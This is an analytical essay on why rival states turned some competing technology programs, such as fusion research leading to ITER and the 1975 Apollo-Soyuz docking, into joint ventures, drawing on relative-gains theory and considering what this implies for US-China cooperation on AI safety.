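# When rival states turned competing technology programs into joint ones, and whether AI could follow

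## How rival states come to share a technology

Governments often develop a technology to get ahead of another government. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear weapons, rockets, human spaceflight and fusion, the reaction that powers the sun. Some of those programs later became joint. Rival powers are now building an experimental fusion reactor, ITER, together in France, and the American and Russian space agencies run the International Space Station with other partners. Satellite navigation programs stayed separate. The United States, Russia, China and the European Union each operate their own system, although all four systems do much the same job.

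Five conditions may explain why some rival states combined their technology programs and others did not: how much military or political value the technology still has, how much it costs, whether scientists on the two sides know each other, whether leaders want a visible agreement at the right moment, and whether the partners can protect their secrets while working together. The same conditions are relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), a field led by the United States and China, which many researchers want to cooperate on safety.

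### What counts as sharing

A rivalry-born program is a state technology program started or greatly enlarged to keep up with or beat another state. Because the definition depends on motive, it includes civilian science as well as weapons. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in *International Partnerships in Large Science Projects* (1995) that since the Second World War the overriding goal of the largest US science projects had been to establish and keep leadership in as many fields as possible. A government with that goal has reason to hesitate over any partner, because whatever the partner learns narrows the lead the project was meant to create.

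A joint venture is a project in which states share money, hardware, staff or control, beyond exchanging results. Plenty of cooperation falls short of that. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, distinguish coordination, in which parties agree on goals and pursue them separately, from collaboration, in which they pursue the goals jointly. For the history of technology it helps to divide cooperation more finely, into four levels:

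- Data exchange: each state does its own work and passes on results. In the early 1960s NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to exchange satellite data on the Earth's magnetic field.
- Coordinated national programs: each state pays for and runs its own program but fits it to the other's. The same two bodies planned to coordinate their weather satellites.
- A joint project: the states build or operate something together for a limited purpose, as when an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit in the Apollo-Soyuz flight of 1975.
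- A common institution: the states set up a standing body with its own staff, budget and rules, as they did for ITER.

Only joint projects and common institutions count as joint ventures here, and they are much rarer than other forms of sharing. By the mid-1990s the United States had made many small scientific agreements with other countries but had little experience building and running a large facility with them.

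### The dispute over relative gains

A state may turn down a joint venture that is expected to benefit both partners. The usual explanation is relative gain, meaning how much a state gains from a deal compared with its rival. For several years around 1990, scholars of international relations debated how much this matters.

Liberal institutionalists such as Robert Keohane and Robert Axelrod accepted that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises, a condition called anarchy. They held that international institutions could still help self-interested states cooperate, chiefly by making it harder to cheat. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, answered for the realists, who see world politics as a struggle among states for security. He argued that cheating was only part of the problem, because a state might trust its partner to keep every promise and still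 fear that the partner would come out stronger. He called states "defensive positionalists" because they compare themselves with others out of fear of falling behind, even when they have no wish to dominate. He quoted the realist Kenneth Waltz, who held that insecure states must ask "Who will gain more?" Waltz reasoned that if a deal divides the gains two to one, the state with the larger share may use it to harm the other.

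Grieco expressed the idea as a formula for a state's utility, U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. A state with k near zero considers only its own payoff. As k rises, a gap in the partner's favor reduces the state's utility more.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, used an example to show that Grieco's formula can contradict the rule Grieco stated in words, that a state will stay out of a deal if its partner stands to gain more. If a state expects 25 units from a deal and its partner expects 60, the state refuses under that rule. But with k at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts. Lieshout considered this a defect in Grieco's theory. For explaining joint ventures, it looks more like a strength of the formula, since rivals do sometimes accept lopsided deals,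 and the formula allows them when k is low enough (here, below about 0.71).

Lieshout's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Grieco compared the two partners with each other but neglected the comparison with having no deal. A state may hate that an ally gains far more from an alliance than it does, but still join because the alternative is destruction by a common enemy.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, modeled how the number of states changes the effect of concern for relative gains. The concern impedes cooperation between two states, but its effect shrinks when there are more, because a state that refuses a deal to hold back one rival also forgoes a gain over all the others. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that the concern comes from the constraints states face rather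 than from a preference for rank, as scholars had assumed. In his model, the same state can care a great deal about relative gains in one setting and hardly at all in another. Waltz's example fits this account, since the unequal split is dangerous only if the winner can use its extra share against the loser.

Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated each other directly in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. He thought Powell's model was constructive but incomplete, because it left out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that his result about the number of states did not depend on the disputed assumptions. None of them conceded entirely, but by then they mostly disagreed about when relative gains matter, a question historical cases can help answer.

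A state that shares technology risks helping its partner learn from the work and become a stronger competitor. Tucker (1991), in *Partners and rivals*, models this risk for a stronger and a weaker partner. Let x be the weaker side's capability divided by the stronger side's. The stronger side's net payoff is cx − αe^x, where c scales the benefits of working together and α measures how much the stronger side minds losing its lead. A very weak partner has little to contribute and a nearly equal one may soon overtake the leader, so the best partner lies in between, at x = ln(c/α). If c is 2 and α is 1, the best partner has about 69 percent of the stronger side's capability, and if α rises to 1.5, the figure drops to about 29 percent. The more a leader worries about its position, the weaker it wants its partner to be. The weaker side can improve its chances by offering a side-payment, an extra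 concession to compensate the leader for its loss of position.

Tucker tested the model on two Franco-German aircraft. The two countries developed the Alpha Jet, a trainer and light attack aircraft, when France had a moderate lead. By the time of the talks on a European fighter in the mid-1980s, German industry had nearly caught up, and France left to build its own. These are only two cases, and the outcomes might have differed simply because a fighter matters more to national defense than a trainer does. Still, France worried about its lead even though West Germany was a close ally.

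### A test that each state must pass

These ideas fit into a simple comparison that a state could make before joining a project:

S + B > w × R + D

This is an illustration, and no government calculates it. S is the cost the state saves by sharing, and B is the political or safety benefit. R is the rival's relative gain, including leakage, the sensitive knowledge that passes to the partner through the project by accident or espionage. The weight w reflects the technology's strategic value, meaning how much the state's military or political position depends on having the technology sooner than its rival, or in a better version. D is the harm from depending on a partner who may deliver late, ask for more or withdraw. Moving D to the left-hand side gives Grieco's formula, with S + B − D as the state's own payoff, R as the gap and w in place of k.

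Suppose S = 4, B = 1, R = 3 and D = 1, in arbitrary units. If w is 2, the state compares S + B = 5 with wR + D = 7 and refuses. If w is 0.5, it compares 5 with 2.5 and joins. The project and the rival's gain are the same in both cases. The decision changes at w = 4/3.

Suppose the technology becomes much more expensive, so that sharing saves the state 8 instead of 4. The rival saves the same extra amount, so R does not change. At w = 2 the state now joins, because joining is worth 9 and refusing is worth 7. At w = 4 it still refuses, because refusing is worth 13, and S would have to exceed 12 for it to join. High costs can therefore lead rivals to share a technology of moderate strategic value, but may not lead them to share one that both consider vital.

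Every partner has to pass the test with its own numbers. In a two-party deal, the state that gains less usually balks, and Tucker's side-payment can help. If the rival in the original example, with w at 2, pays the state half a unit, the state's savings rise to 4.5. The gap falls from 3 to 2, because the state gains the half unit that the rival loses. The state then compares 5.5 with 5 and joins. This works for gains that money can offset, but a rival that has learned how to build a better missile cannot give that knowledge back.

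The reasons Bucknall and colleagues give for cooperation between rivals mostly concern the left-hand side. Rivals pool money and expertise when a project costs more than any one of them can manage, which is S. They also cooperate to control a danger that crosses borders or to make each other's behavior more predictable, both of which are part of B. The Open Skies Treaty, for instance, let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. One of their examples also involves the right-hand side. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that block unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, so B was large, and R was small because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

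A state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, w, depends on the partner as well as the technology. According to Tucker's summary, Grieco expected a state to be more sensitive when the partner is a long-standing adversary, when the issue is security and when the state's own power is declining. Sensitivity also rises when a gain converts easily into new capabilities, in the same field or in others.

Each of the five conditions acts mainly on one part of the test:

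| Condition | Term | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Falling strategic value | w | The rival's gain counts for less |
| Cost sharing | S | Each state saves more than it would alone |
| Scientist networks | B | Officials learn of benefits they had missed or doubted |
| Political timing | B | An agreement is worth more to leaders at certain moments |
| Protecting secrets | R | Less knowledge leaks to the partner |

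The side effects are harder to put in a table. Cost sharing means dividing a project's expense among states, in cash or in kind. An in-kind contribution consists of finished components or services. It can reduce leakage, since a state can deliver a working part without teaching anyone how to make it, but it also raises D, because nobody else may be able to supply that part if the state leaves. A scientist network, meaning lasting working contacts between researchers in rival states, with or without official backing, can correct exaggerated fears about the other side, but it also gives knowledge more ways to leak. Political timing can help or hurt. When relations sour, the leader who signed the agreement may lose support at home, and B turns negative.

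Verification means checking that a partner is doing what it promised, ideally without seeing its secrets. It matters for both B and R, because there is a safety benefit only if the partner keeps its word, and an inspector who can confirm this without looking at the design causes little additional leakage.

The comparison leaves out a lot. It treats a state as a single decision-maker, but a finance ministry may care mostly about S and a defense ministry mostly about R. It also describes a single decision, while partners in a long project choose again at every budget and every crisis whether to take part. A state that joined when w was low may want to leave after w rises.

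### Frontier AI and the choice of cases

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. AI safety collaboration is joint work to prevent accidents, misuse or loss of human control of AI, rather than to make AI more capable. It could include shared research or an incident channel, an agreed line for one government to warn another of a serious AI incident. But safety work can also make AI more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers and also improved performance. They also warn that a partner could learn sensitive national security information from joint tests, or hide a backdoor (a concealed way in) in jointly built software. R is therefore above zero even when the stated purpose is safety.

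The historical cases all involve programs that grew out of competition between states, and each clearly shows at least one of the five conditions. Fusion research lost much of its military value early on. President Kennedy's 1963 offer to go to the Moon with the Soviet Union, and the Apollo-Soyuz flight, depended heavily on political timing. The space station and the large particle accelerators show how far cost sharing can go. Contacts between American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories severely tested scientist networks and the protection of secrets. Studying only successful joint ventures would introduce selection bias, so the cases should also include satellite navigation and other programs that stayed national.

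None of these technologies closely resembles AI, and critics of historical comparisons emphasize this. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the main objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, and private companies do much of the work. Hatz replies that many uses of the comparison don't require the two technologies to be alike, because a past case can supply concepts, widen the range of policies people consider, or warn of a mistake. This defense is fair, though it supports using history to raise questions more than to make predictions.

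In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. According to one of the studies that Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected it because it looked like an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. The study concludes that rivals are unlikely to see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

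## Fusion energy research, from secrecy to ITER

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The easiest fusion reaction to achieve turns deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into helium and a fast neutron. A hydrogen bomb does this in an instant, but a power plant would have to do it steadily, which means heating the fuel to more than 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have split into nuclei and electrons, and no solid container can hold it. Most early researchers therefore tried to hold it with magnetic fields. By 1951, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were all doing such research in secret.

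### Why governments classified fusion

Governments kept fusion research secret mainly because a reactor would produce neutrons. A strong neutron source can turn common uranium into plutonium, thorium into uranium-233 and lithium into tritium, all of which are useful in nuclear weapons. Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm, who were also working on the Soviet hydrogen bomb, drew up plans for a magnetic fusion reactor in 1950 and 1951. *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001) reports Sakharov's calculation that the reactor could make up to 100 grams of tritium or 8 kilograms of uranium-233 a day. Eight kilograms of uranium-233 is roughly enough for one bomb, by the standard that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses today. The paper concludes from Sakharov's figures that the prospect of bomb material decided the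 Soviet government's approval.

They also write that the strongest motive in both Moscow and Washington was to avoid falling behind the other side in weapons. The immediate push came from Argentina, where President Juan Perón announced on March 25, 1951, that a physicist in a secret island laboratory had achieved controlled fusion. The claim was false, but it spurred both governments to act. A Soviet minister burst into the office of Igor Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet nuclear program, with a magazine report of the Argentine success, and Stalin signed the order for a fusion program on May 5. Six days later, the US Atomic Energy Commission discussed a proposal from Lyman Spitzer of Princeton, who had started thinking about a reactor after hearing the same news.

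Britain classified its research a little earlier. *Fusion Research in the UK 1945-1960* (Hendry and Lawson, 1993) traces the decision to John Cockcroft, the director of the Harwell atomic laboratory, who argued that fusion might breed plutonium. Officials were also nervous because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist, had just been caught spying for the Soviet Union. But Fuchs had known all about the British fusion work, so Moscow presumably did too, and Hendry and Lawson find the attempt at secrecy "rather strange" in retrospect. Peter Thonemann, who led the main experiments, objected to classifying the work for anything other than commercial reasons. Nevertheless, a meeting at Harwell in November 1950 agreed to hide Britain's pursuit of fusion and the likelihood that the experiments could lead to it.

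Secrecy hindered fusion research in both Britain and the Soviet Union. George Thomson of Imperial College London withdrew a substantial paper on thermonuclear reactions, and two physicists there moved to other work because they did not want to do classified research. In Moscow, only a few senior researchers outside the project knew what was happening in the fusion building. Even top secret Soviet reports used code words, with "goo" for plasma and "altitude" for temperature.

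### Kurchatov's lecture and the Geneva conference

By the mid-1950s nobody was close to a reactor. Soviet physicists had put most of their effort into the pinch, which runs a strong electric current through a gas to create a magnetic field that squeezes the gas. The temperature should have risen with the square of the current, but the plasma became unstable and the temperature stopped rising. Their ring-shaped machines did no better, staying below half a million degrees. Shafranov and colleagues describe a period of "profound pessimism", during which Kurchatov decided that the program needed to be declassified. He began in 1955 with a domestic conference that was still secret but had a much wider audience than before. The conference helped bring in Boris Kadomtsev, who soon left weapons work and became one of the field's best theorists.

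In April 1956 Kurchatov traveled to Britain with the Soviet leaders Nikita Khrushchev and Nikolai Bulganin and lectured to about 300 physicists at Harwell. ITER's *60 years ago* recounts that he showed equations, diagrams and high-speed photographs of pinch experiments, and described bursts of neutrons and X-rays that his institute could not fully explain. The British physicists learned that Soviet scientists had been doing nearly the same work. Kurchatov did not propose a joint program or disclose everything. Sakharov and Tamm's reports describing their reactor stayed secret until 1958.

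Archives and memoirs do not establish why he gave the lecture. ITER suggests that he probably thought fusion would take more resources than any one nation had, and that he enjoyed showing his hosts that Soviet science was at least as advanced as theirs. The Soviet Union had also tested its own hydrogen bomb by then, so it no longer needed to worry that openness about fusion would leave it without one.

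Western governments were slow to respond. Many American officials suspected a trick to draw secrets out of naive physicists. In the House of Commons, the MP William Warbey asked whether Britain could now publish equivalent information, and the government replied two weeks later that the lecture did not require "any special acceleration" of declassification (Hansard, 1956).

That September, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) privately debated a proposal to declassify basic fusion research. Commissioner Harold Vance argued that more scientists could then contribute, which would raise the chance of a major discovery or shorten the time needed to build a reactor. Chairman Lewis Strauss worried about leakage. He recalled that the United States had published the basic theory of gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium, and he thought the Russians had probably built their own process on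 it. The AEC voted three to one, with Strauss against, to approach Britain about a joint classification guide based on the more open policy.

In January 1958, before the two allies had fully opened their programs, researchers at Harwell announced that ZETA, a large ring-shaped pinch machine, had reached more than 3 million degrees. The announcement caused a sensation, but the result turned out to be wrong. On August 30 the American and British delegations to a United Nations conference in Geneva announced that they were declassifying all their research on controlled fusion. Strauss, who had voted against a much smaller step two years earlier, headed the American delegation.

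The Soviet Union also released its research for the conference. Smirnov (2009), in *Tokamak foundation in USSR/Russia 1950–1990*, counts 105 fusion papers at Geneva from several countries. The papers showed that the separate programs had taken almost identical directions, apparently without leaks between them, so a state that published its results gave its rivals little they did not already have. For the next decade, though, cooperation mostly meant exchanging data at conferences rather than doing joint research, and even that had limits. When American physicists successfully nominated Mikhail Ioffe, a Soviet colleague, for a Ford Prize, his superiors ordered him to refuse it.

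### A British thermometer in Moscow

The first joint experiment came from a scientific dispute. At a conference in Novosibirsk in 1968, Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, reported that a machine called T-3 had reached about 10 million degrees. T-3 was a tokamak, a ring-shaped device descended from the Sakharov and Tamm design. Magnets around the ring and a current in the plasma create magnetic fields that together hold the plasma away from the walls. Soviet researchers also reported that T-3 held its heat about ten times as long as other machines.

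Many Western physicists did not believe the temperature the Soviet team reported. The team had inferred it partly from the plasma's effect on the magnetic field, and Spitzer had already said that the Soviet methods could not give authentic results. Artsimovich responded by inviting physicists from Culham, the British fusion laboratory, to measure the temperature in Moscow with their own equipment.

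Culham had developed a more direct method, laser scattering. Researchers fire a short pulse of laser light of a single wavelength into the plasma. Electrons scatter a tiny part of the light, and their motion shifts its wavelength toward the red or the blue. Hotter electrons move faster and spread the wavelengths more widely, so the width of the spread gives the temperature. The amount of scattered light gives the density. The method also measures one small region of the plasma, while the Soviet magnetic measurements covered all of it.

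The British team brought five tonnes of equipment to the Kurchatov Institute in the spring of 1969. ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* describes how they opened the ring of the T-3 tokamak to fit windows and set up the laser on vibration-proof benches. The vibration was severe because huge flywheel generators powered T-3 and the sand under the concrete floor had sunk. ITER's *Science collaboration in the time of the Cold War*, drawing on team member Mike Forrest's later memoir of the visit, dates the first clear result to July 22. By early August the team had fired the laser into about 88 plasma shots, most of which gave temperatures around 10 million degrees.

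Nicol Peacock and his colleagues, one of them Soviet, published the measurements in *Nature* that November. They reported electron temperatures of 100 to 1,000 electronvolts (about 1 million to more than 10 million degrees) and densities of 10 to 30 trillion electrons per cubic centimeter. Their results agreed with the Soviet ones where the two could be compared directly.

Princeton decided at once to convert its largest machine from a stellarator, a rival design, into a tokamak. It matched the T-3 results six months later, and laboratories in France, West Germany and Japan also took up tokamaks. By proving its claim, the Soviet Union gave up most of its lead. If Moscow had still expected tokamaks to produce bomb material, it would have had good reason to leave the Western skeptics unconvinced. Its willingness to let them check suggests that w, the weight a state puts on its rival's gain,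 had become very small in this field.

The visit was also an early case of verification, and an unusually easy one. The British used instruments they trusted and needed access to one machine for a few months, without seeing anything else at an institute that had been home to the Soviet nuclear weapons program. Both sides also had reason to cooperate, since the Soviets needed a credible witness and the British needed a hot plasma to prove their method.

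### From a design workshop to a common institution

After the 1973 oil crisis, the need for energy became a reason to spend more on fusion. Annual US fusion spending rose fivefold between 1973 and 1980, according to *核聚变全球竞赛* (2026), an article about the global fusion race on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Fusion machines also grew larger, and the next step, a reactor-sized tokamak, looked expensive for any single country.

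In 1978 the Soviet Union proposed that the main fusion powers design such a machine together through the IAEA. The International Tokamak Reactor (INTOR) workshop began the next year. Experts from the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community met in Vienna several times a year and did most of the calculations at home between meetings. INTOR survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the freeze in East-West relations that followed. It cost little and committed no government to building anything, which probably helped it last. By the mid-1980s the scientists had a shared design and a long list of agreed technical problems, but no one involved had the authority to order construction.

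When Ronald Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985, they disagreed sharply about missile defense and needed something they could agree on. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist who had promoted INTOR, was advising Gorbachev. The joint statement from the summit called for "the widest practicable development of international cooperation" in fusion. The four INTOR partners began a conceptual design for ITER in 1988 and signed an agreement on detailed engineering in 1992, by which time Russia had replaced the Soviet Union. Since they could not agree on one site for the design team, they split it among Germany, Japan and California.

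By 1998 the team had designed a reactor that would produce 1,500 megawatts of fusion power and cost about $6 billion in 1989 prices. None of the governments was eager to pay for it. Oil was cheap, the Cold War was over, and the US Congress had grown tired of hearing that fusion power was 25 years away. By 1999 the United States had left the project. ITER had lost much of its political benefit for Washington, and Congress no longer wanted the reactor, even with the cost shared.

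Europe, Japan and Russia continued with a smaller design of about 500 megawatts, at roughly half the cost. In 2003 the United States came back and China joined, followed by South Korea and later India. The enlarged group then spent two years deadlocked over where to build. The United States and South Korea supported a Japanese site, while China and Russia joined the Europeans in supporting Cadarache in southern France. Japan gave way in 2005 in return for extra staff posts and manufacturing orders, along with European money for fusion research facilities in Japan. Tucker's model of rival partners predicts this kind of side-payment, although this one went to a close ally and the prize was mainly industrial.

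The seven members signed the ITER agreement in Paris on November 21, 2006. It created an international organization with its own staff and a council on which every member sits. As host, the European Union pays 45.5 percent of construction costs, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay 9.1 percent each. All members have access to the results, so a state paying 9.1 percent can learn as much as Europe can, if it has the scientists to use them.

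### Paying in parts

About nine-tenths of the contributions to ITER are in kind. Each member has a domestic agency that orders components from its own industry and ships them to France. The agreement assigns each component a fixed credit, which the member earns whatever the component costs. Governments like this arrangement because they spend the money at home. The arrangement also makes ITER's total cost impossible to state with confidence, because members pay different prices and do not all publish them.

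ITER's seven members all wanted experience with the most advanced technology, so they often divided the work on a single component. Europe makes five of the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that holds the plasma, and South Korea makes the other four. Japan and Europe share production of the large D-shaped magnets. Dividing the work this way was sensible in terms of relative gains, because no member could monopolize a critical skill. But it seriously complicated the engineering, since parts from factories on different continents have to fit together to within millimeters. A design change that helps the whole project may raise one member's costs without raising its credit, which gives that member a reason to resist.

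The effects were plain by 2022. Some vacuum vessel sectors did not match their specified shape where workers had to weld them together, and cooling pipes on the machine's heat shields had cracked. In 2023 ITER lifted out an installed module for repairs. Dependence on national budgets also caused trouble, as when Congress provided only a small part of the money requested for ITER in 2008. The novelty of the machine, weak management, the pandemic and questions from the French nuclear regulator added to the delays. But a central organization with cash to spend could have moved work away from a late supplier much more easily than the in-kind system allowed.

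In 2006 the members hoped to produce a first plasma in 2016. In 2024 ITER proposed a schedule that would start research operations in 2034 and experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors warned that the estimated cost of the European contribution had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power*).

The same arrangement has made ITER hard to break up. Russia shipped a large ring-shaped magnet from St. Petersburg in late 2022, months after its full invasion of Ukraine. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Moscow still has a role in the project despite European Union sanctions. Removing Russia would mean finding someone else to make specialized parts. This dependence raises D, the risk of relying on a partner, before a state joins, and it also makes separation harder afterward.

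### Low military value or slow progress

The opening of fusion research has two plausible explanations. Smirnov favors the first, that secrecy was unnecessary because magnetic fusion machines had no likely military use. By the mid-1950s there was certainly less demand for a new neutron source to make plutonium and tritium. Ordinary reactors were making plutonium in large amounts, and hydrogen bombs had begun to use a solid lithium fuel that produces tritium inside the weapon as it explodes.

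The second explanation is that fusion research was going badly, so states had little to lose by sharing it. The dates fit this better. Kurchatov turned to openness when work on his machines had stalled, and Vance wanted declassification because it might speed up a slow program. British officials had tied secrecy to progress from the start. In a paper for the November 1950 meeting, Thonemann and a Harwell colleague recommended keeping the new work secret at least until a high-power reactor no longer seemed practical.

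Fusion's slow progress and its lack of military use are partly the same cause, since a reactor that does not work makes no bomb material. Two episodes suggest that slow progress was not the main reason the field stayed open. If it had been, governments should have started closing the field again after the T-3 tokamak's great success in 1968 and 1969, but the field became more open. Laser fusion, in which powerful lasers compress a small pellet of fuel, also made slow progress for decades, but its physics is close to that of a hydrogen bomb, and the United States kept much of it secret until the early 1990s.

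Low military value therefore seems to have been the more important condition, because fusion research that did have military value stayed closed. Slow progress explains the timing, because it showed officials that their fears about neutrons were premature and gave them a reason to want foreign help. It also kept fusion far from the market for half a century, so governments rarely had to ask who would profit from a working power plant.

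### Competition as a payoff comes closer

ITER is finally being assembled. Workers installed the sixth of nine modules of its central chamber in July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The last European piece reached the site in October, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). The seventh module was installed on November 25 and 26, and the other two are expected to be in place by the middle of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

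ITER's members are also racing each other to build fusion power plants. In June 2026 the US Department of Energy published a national plan that aims for commercial fusion power in the mid-2030s, before ITER is due to burn tritium. Xinhua's *U.S. releases roadmap for fusion science, technology* (2026) reports that the department wants to strengthen American leadership in a "global race". China founded a state fusion company in July 2025 with 15 billion yuan (about $2 billion) in capital. It is also building a tokamak called BEST in Hefei and plans to finish it in 2027. *China's Fusion Reactor on Track for Ignition by 2027, Threatening U.S. Lead* (Zaremba, 2026) reports that China's new five-year plan lists fusion among eight frontier technologies.

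The United States and China each lead in some respects. Huxiu counts 30 active fusion companies in the United States, which receives more than 55 percent of the world's private equity investment in fusion. China holds 47 percent of the patents on fusion devices and has a more complete supply chain, though it trails Japan in some technologies, including the systems that breed tritium. Some of China's strength comes from earlier sharing. After Soviet physicists had finished with T-7, the first large tokamak with superconducting magnets, they gave it to China. The institute in Hefei that received it later built China's own superconducting tokamak.

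Private money has also changed the field. *Nuclear fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (Tracey, 2026) reports that the industry raised a record $4.48 billion in the 12 months to July 2026 and has raised $14.24 billion since 2021. Companies that hope to sell reactors have patents and investors to protect, and so have less reason to publish than Artsimovich had. Governments in Europe are moving the same way. France, which hosts ITER, announced its own ten-year fusion strategy in November 2026 (World Nuclear News, *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development*, 2026). The European Commission followed in December with a plan to have rules and financing ready by 2034 for companies to build the first commercial plants.

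So far the competition has drawn new money and ambition to national programs, but no member has left ITER. The members had always expected to build their own demonstration plants after ITER, so they could cooperate on the science first and compete commercially later. That competition has now started early, and it may also be premature because fusion is still unproven at commercial scale, as Marshall (2026) notes in *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*. A firm that got a plant working in the 2030s would put much more strain on ITER than investors' hopes have. Until then, a member that left would give up results it has largely paid for, while its rivals would still receive them.

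## The Moon offer of 1963 and the Apollo-Soyuz flight

Human spaceflight was harder to share than fusion because the same rockets could carry people or nuclear warheads. Even so, President John F. Kennedy proposed to the Soviet Union in 1963 that the first trip to the Moon be a joint expedition, but the two countries never undertook one. In the early 1970s President Richard Nixon's administration proposed a docking in Earth orbit, and two crews carried it out in July 1975. Since the rivals and the field were the same both times, the difference in outcome must come from what changed in between or from what each president proposed.

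### Kennedy's speech and its reception

When Kennedy committed the United States in May 1961 to landing on the Moon, he wanted to beat the Soviet Union. A month earlier he had asked his vice president whether any space program promised dramatic results "in which we could win". Yet within two weeks of announcing the goal, he suggested to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that they go together. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the U.S. and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate*, Khrushchev reportedly said no, then "Why not?", and then that disarmament had to come first. In February 1962 Kennedy asked his officials for "new and concrete proposals" for joint space work, and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, recorded the request in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 129*. The result was the small set of agreements between NASA and the Soviet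 Academy of Sciences on satellite data and weather.

Kennedy made the larger offer publicly at the United Nations on September 20, 1963. He asked why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition" and why the two countries should duplicate so much research, construction and spending.

Kennedy had two apparent motives, better relations and lower costs. The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo* traces the idea to a speechwriter, Arthur Schlesinger, who wanted a dramatic gesture toward Moscow and thought a joint flight would also save both countries a lot of money. The historian John Logsdon connects the offer to the peace strategy that Kennedy adopted after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The first step was the August 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests, and a joint Moon flight was to be the next. Money was also a growing worry, since Kennedy had asked Congress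 for $5.7 billion for NASA and got $5.2 billion. But another historian, Giles Alston, doubts that fear of Congress played much part, because the White House did not consult Congress before the speech.

Congress reacted badly. Olin Teague, who chaired the House subcommittee on human spaceflight, wrote to Kennedy three days later to ask whether he was giving up the goal of landing by 1970. The White House replied that a strong national program and willingness to cooperate supported each other. Teague told his staff that he would as soon cooperate with a rattlesnake. A House subcommittee that controlled NASA's money came within one vote of cutting the agency's budget to $4.2 billion. Aviation Week's *Kennedy's Offer Stirs Confusion, Dismay*, a reprint of its report from that month, says most observers concluded either that the United States could not reach the Moon in time or that it no longer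 wanted to pay. Kennedy had promoted Apollo, the Moon program, as a contest with the Soviet Union, so an offer to share it weakened the case for funding it.

The Soviet government said almost nothing in public. Most of what historians know about the private reaction comes from Khrushchev's son Sergei, an engineer. He recalled that his father was generally receptive, and that they agreed a joint project would cut costs and leave Soviet prestige intact. The Strategic Rocket Forces, which controlled Soviet nuclear missiles, were firmly opposed. A son's recollections are thin evidence, and some historians think Khrushchev saw the offer as a ploy to open up Soviet society and gain access to Soviet technology. But the rocket forces' objection is easy to believe, because a joint mission would have brought Americans close to Soviet rockets and launch sites.

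A more basic problem was that in 1963 the Soviet Union had no approved program to land people on the Moon. The government adopted one only in August 1964, after the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, told Khrushchev that it would cost about $4 billion. Kennedy was therefore offering to merge Apollo with a program that did not yet exist, and to save Moscow money it had not decided to spend.

Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963. President Lyndon Johnson repeated the offer at the United Nations ten days later, but Khrushchev had no personal relationship with him, and the Soviet leadership no longer seriously considered the idea.

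### Webb's plan for sharing in steps

Shortly before his death, Kennedy ordered a study of what the two space programs could do together. James Webb, the administrator of NASA, sent the results to Johnson on January 31, 1964, after consulting the State Department, the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency. The results are an unusually frank account of how the United States weighed working with the Soviet Union.

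Webb began with guidelines, the first of which was that the aim should be lasting and substantive cooperation rather than propaganda. Each side's obligations should be clear and comparable. The United States should accept no arrangement that made it depend on Soviet performance, and it should share security-related information only in return for comparable information that it could verify. Other countries should be able to take part and see the results.

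These rules left very little room for a joint landing. In this report's comparison for joint ventures, S + B > w × R + D, the dependence rule keeps D, the harm from relying on a partner, close to zero, and the security rule limits R, the rival's gain. Two countries that land on the Moon together have to rely on each other somewhere, so Webb's guidelines excluded what Kennedy had proposed.

Webb preferred to start small and build confidence in four steps:

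1. The Soviet Academy would catch up on its existing promises. NASA had sent it a list of urgent tasks in August 1963 and heard nothing until December.
2. The two sides would exchange results from past human flights, including medical and training data.
3. Each would describe its lunar program in outline.
4. Each would describe its program in more detail, so that they could look for conflicts, wasteful duplication and chances to work together.

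The second step would test Soviet honesty. The United States had already published most of its results, so it would give away little, and it could check some of the Soviet answers against other sources. Webb expected serious security questions to arise only at the fourth step. By then, the earlier exchanges would have shown whether the Soviet side was telling the truth.

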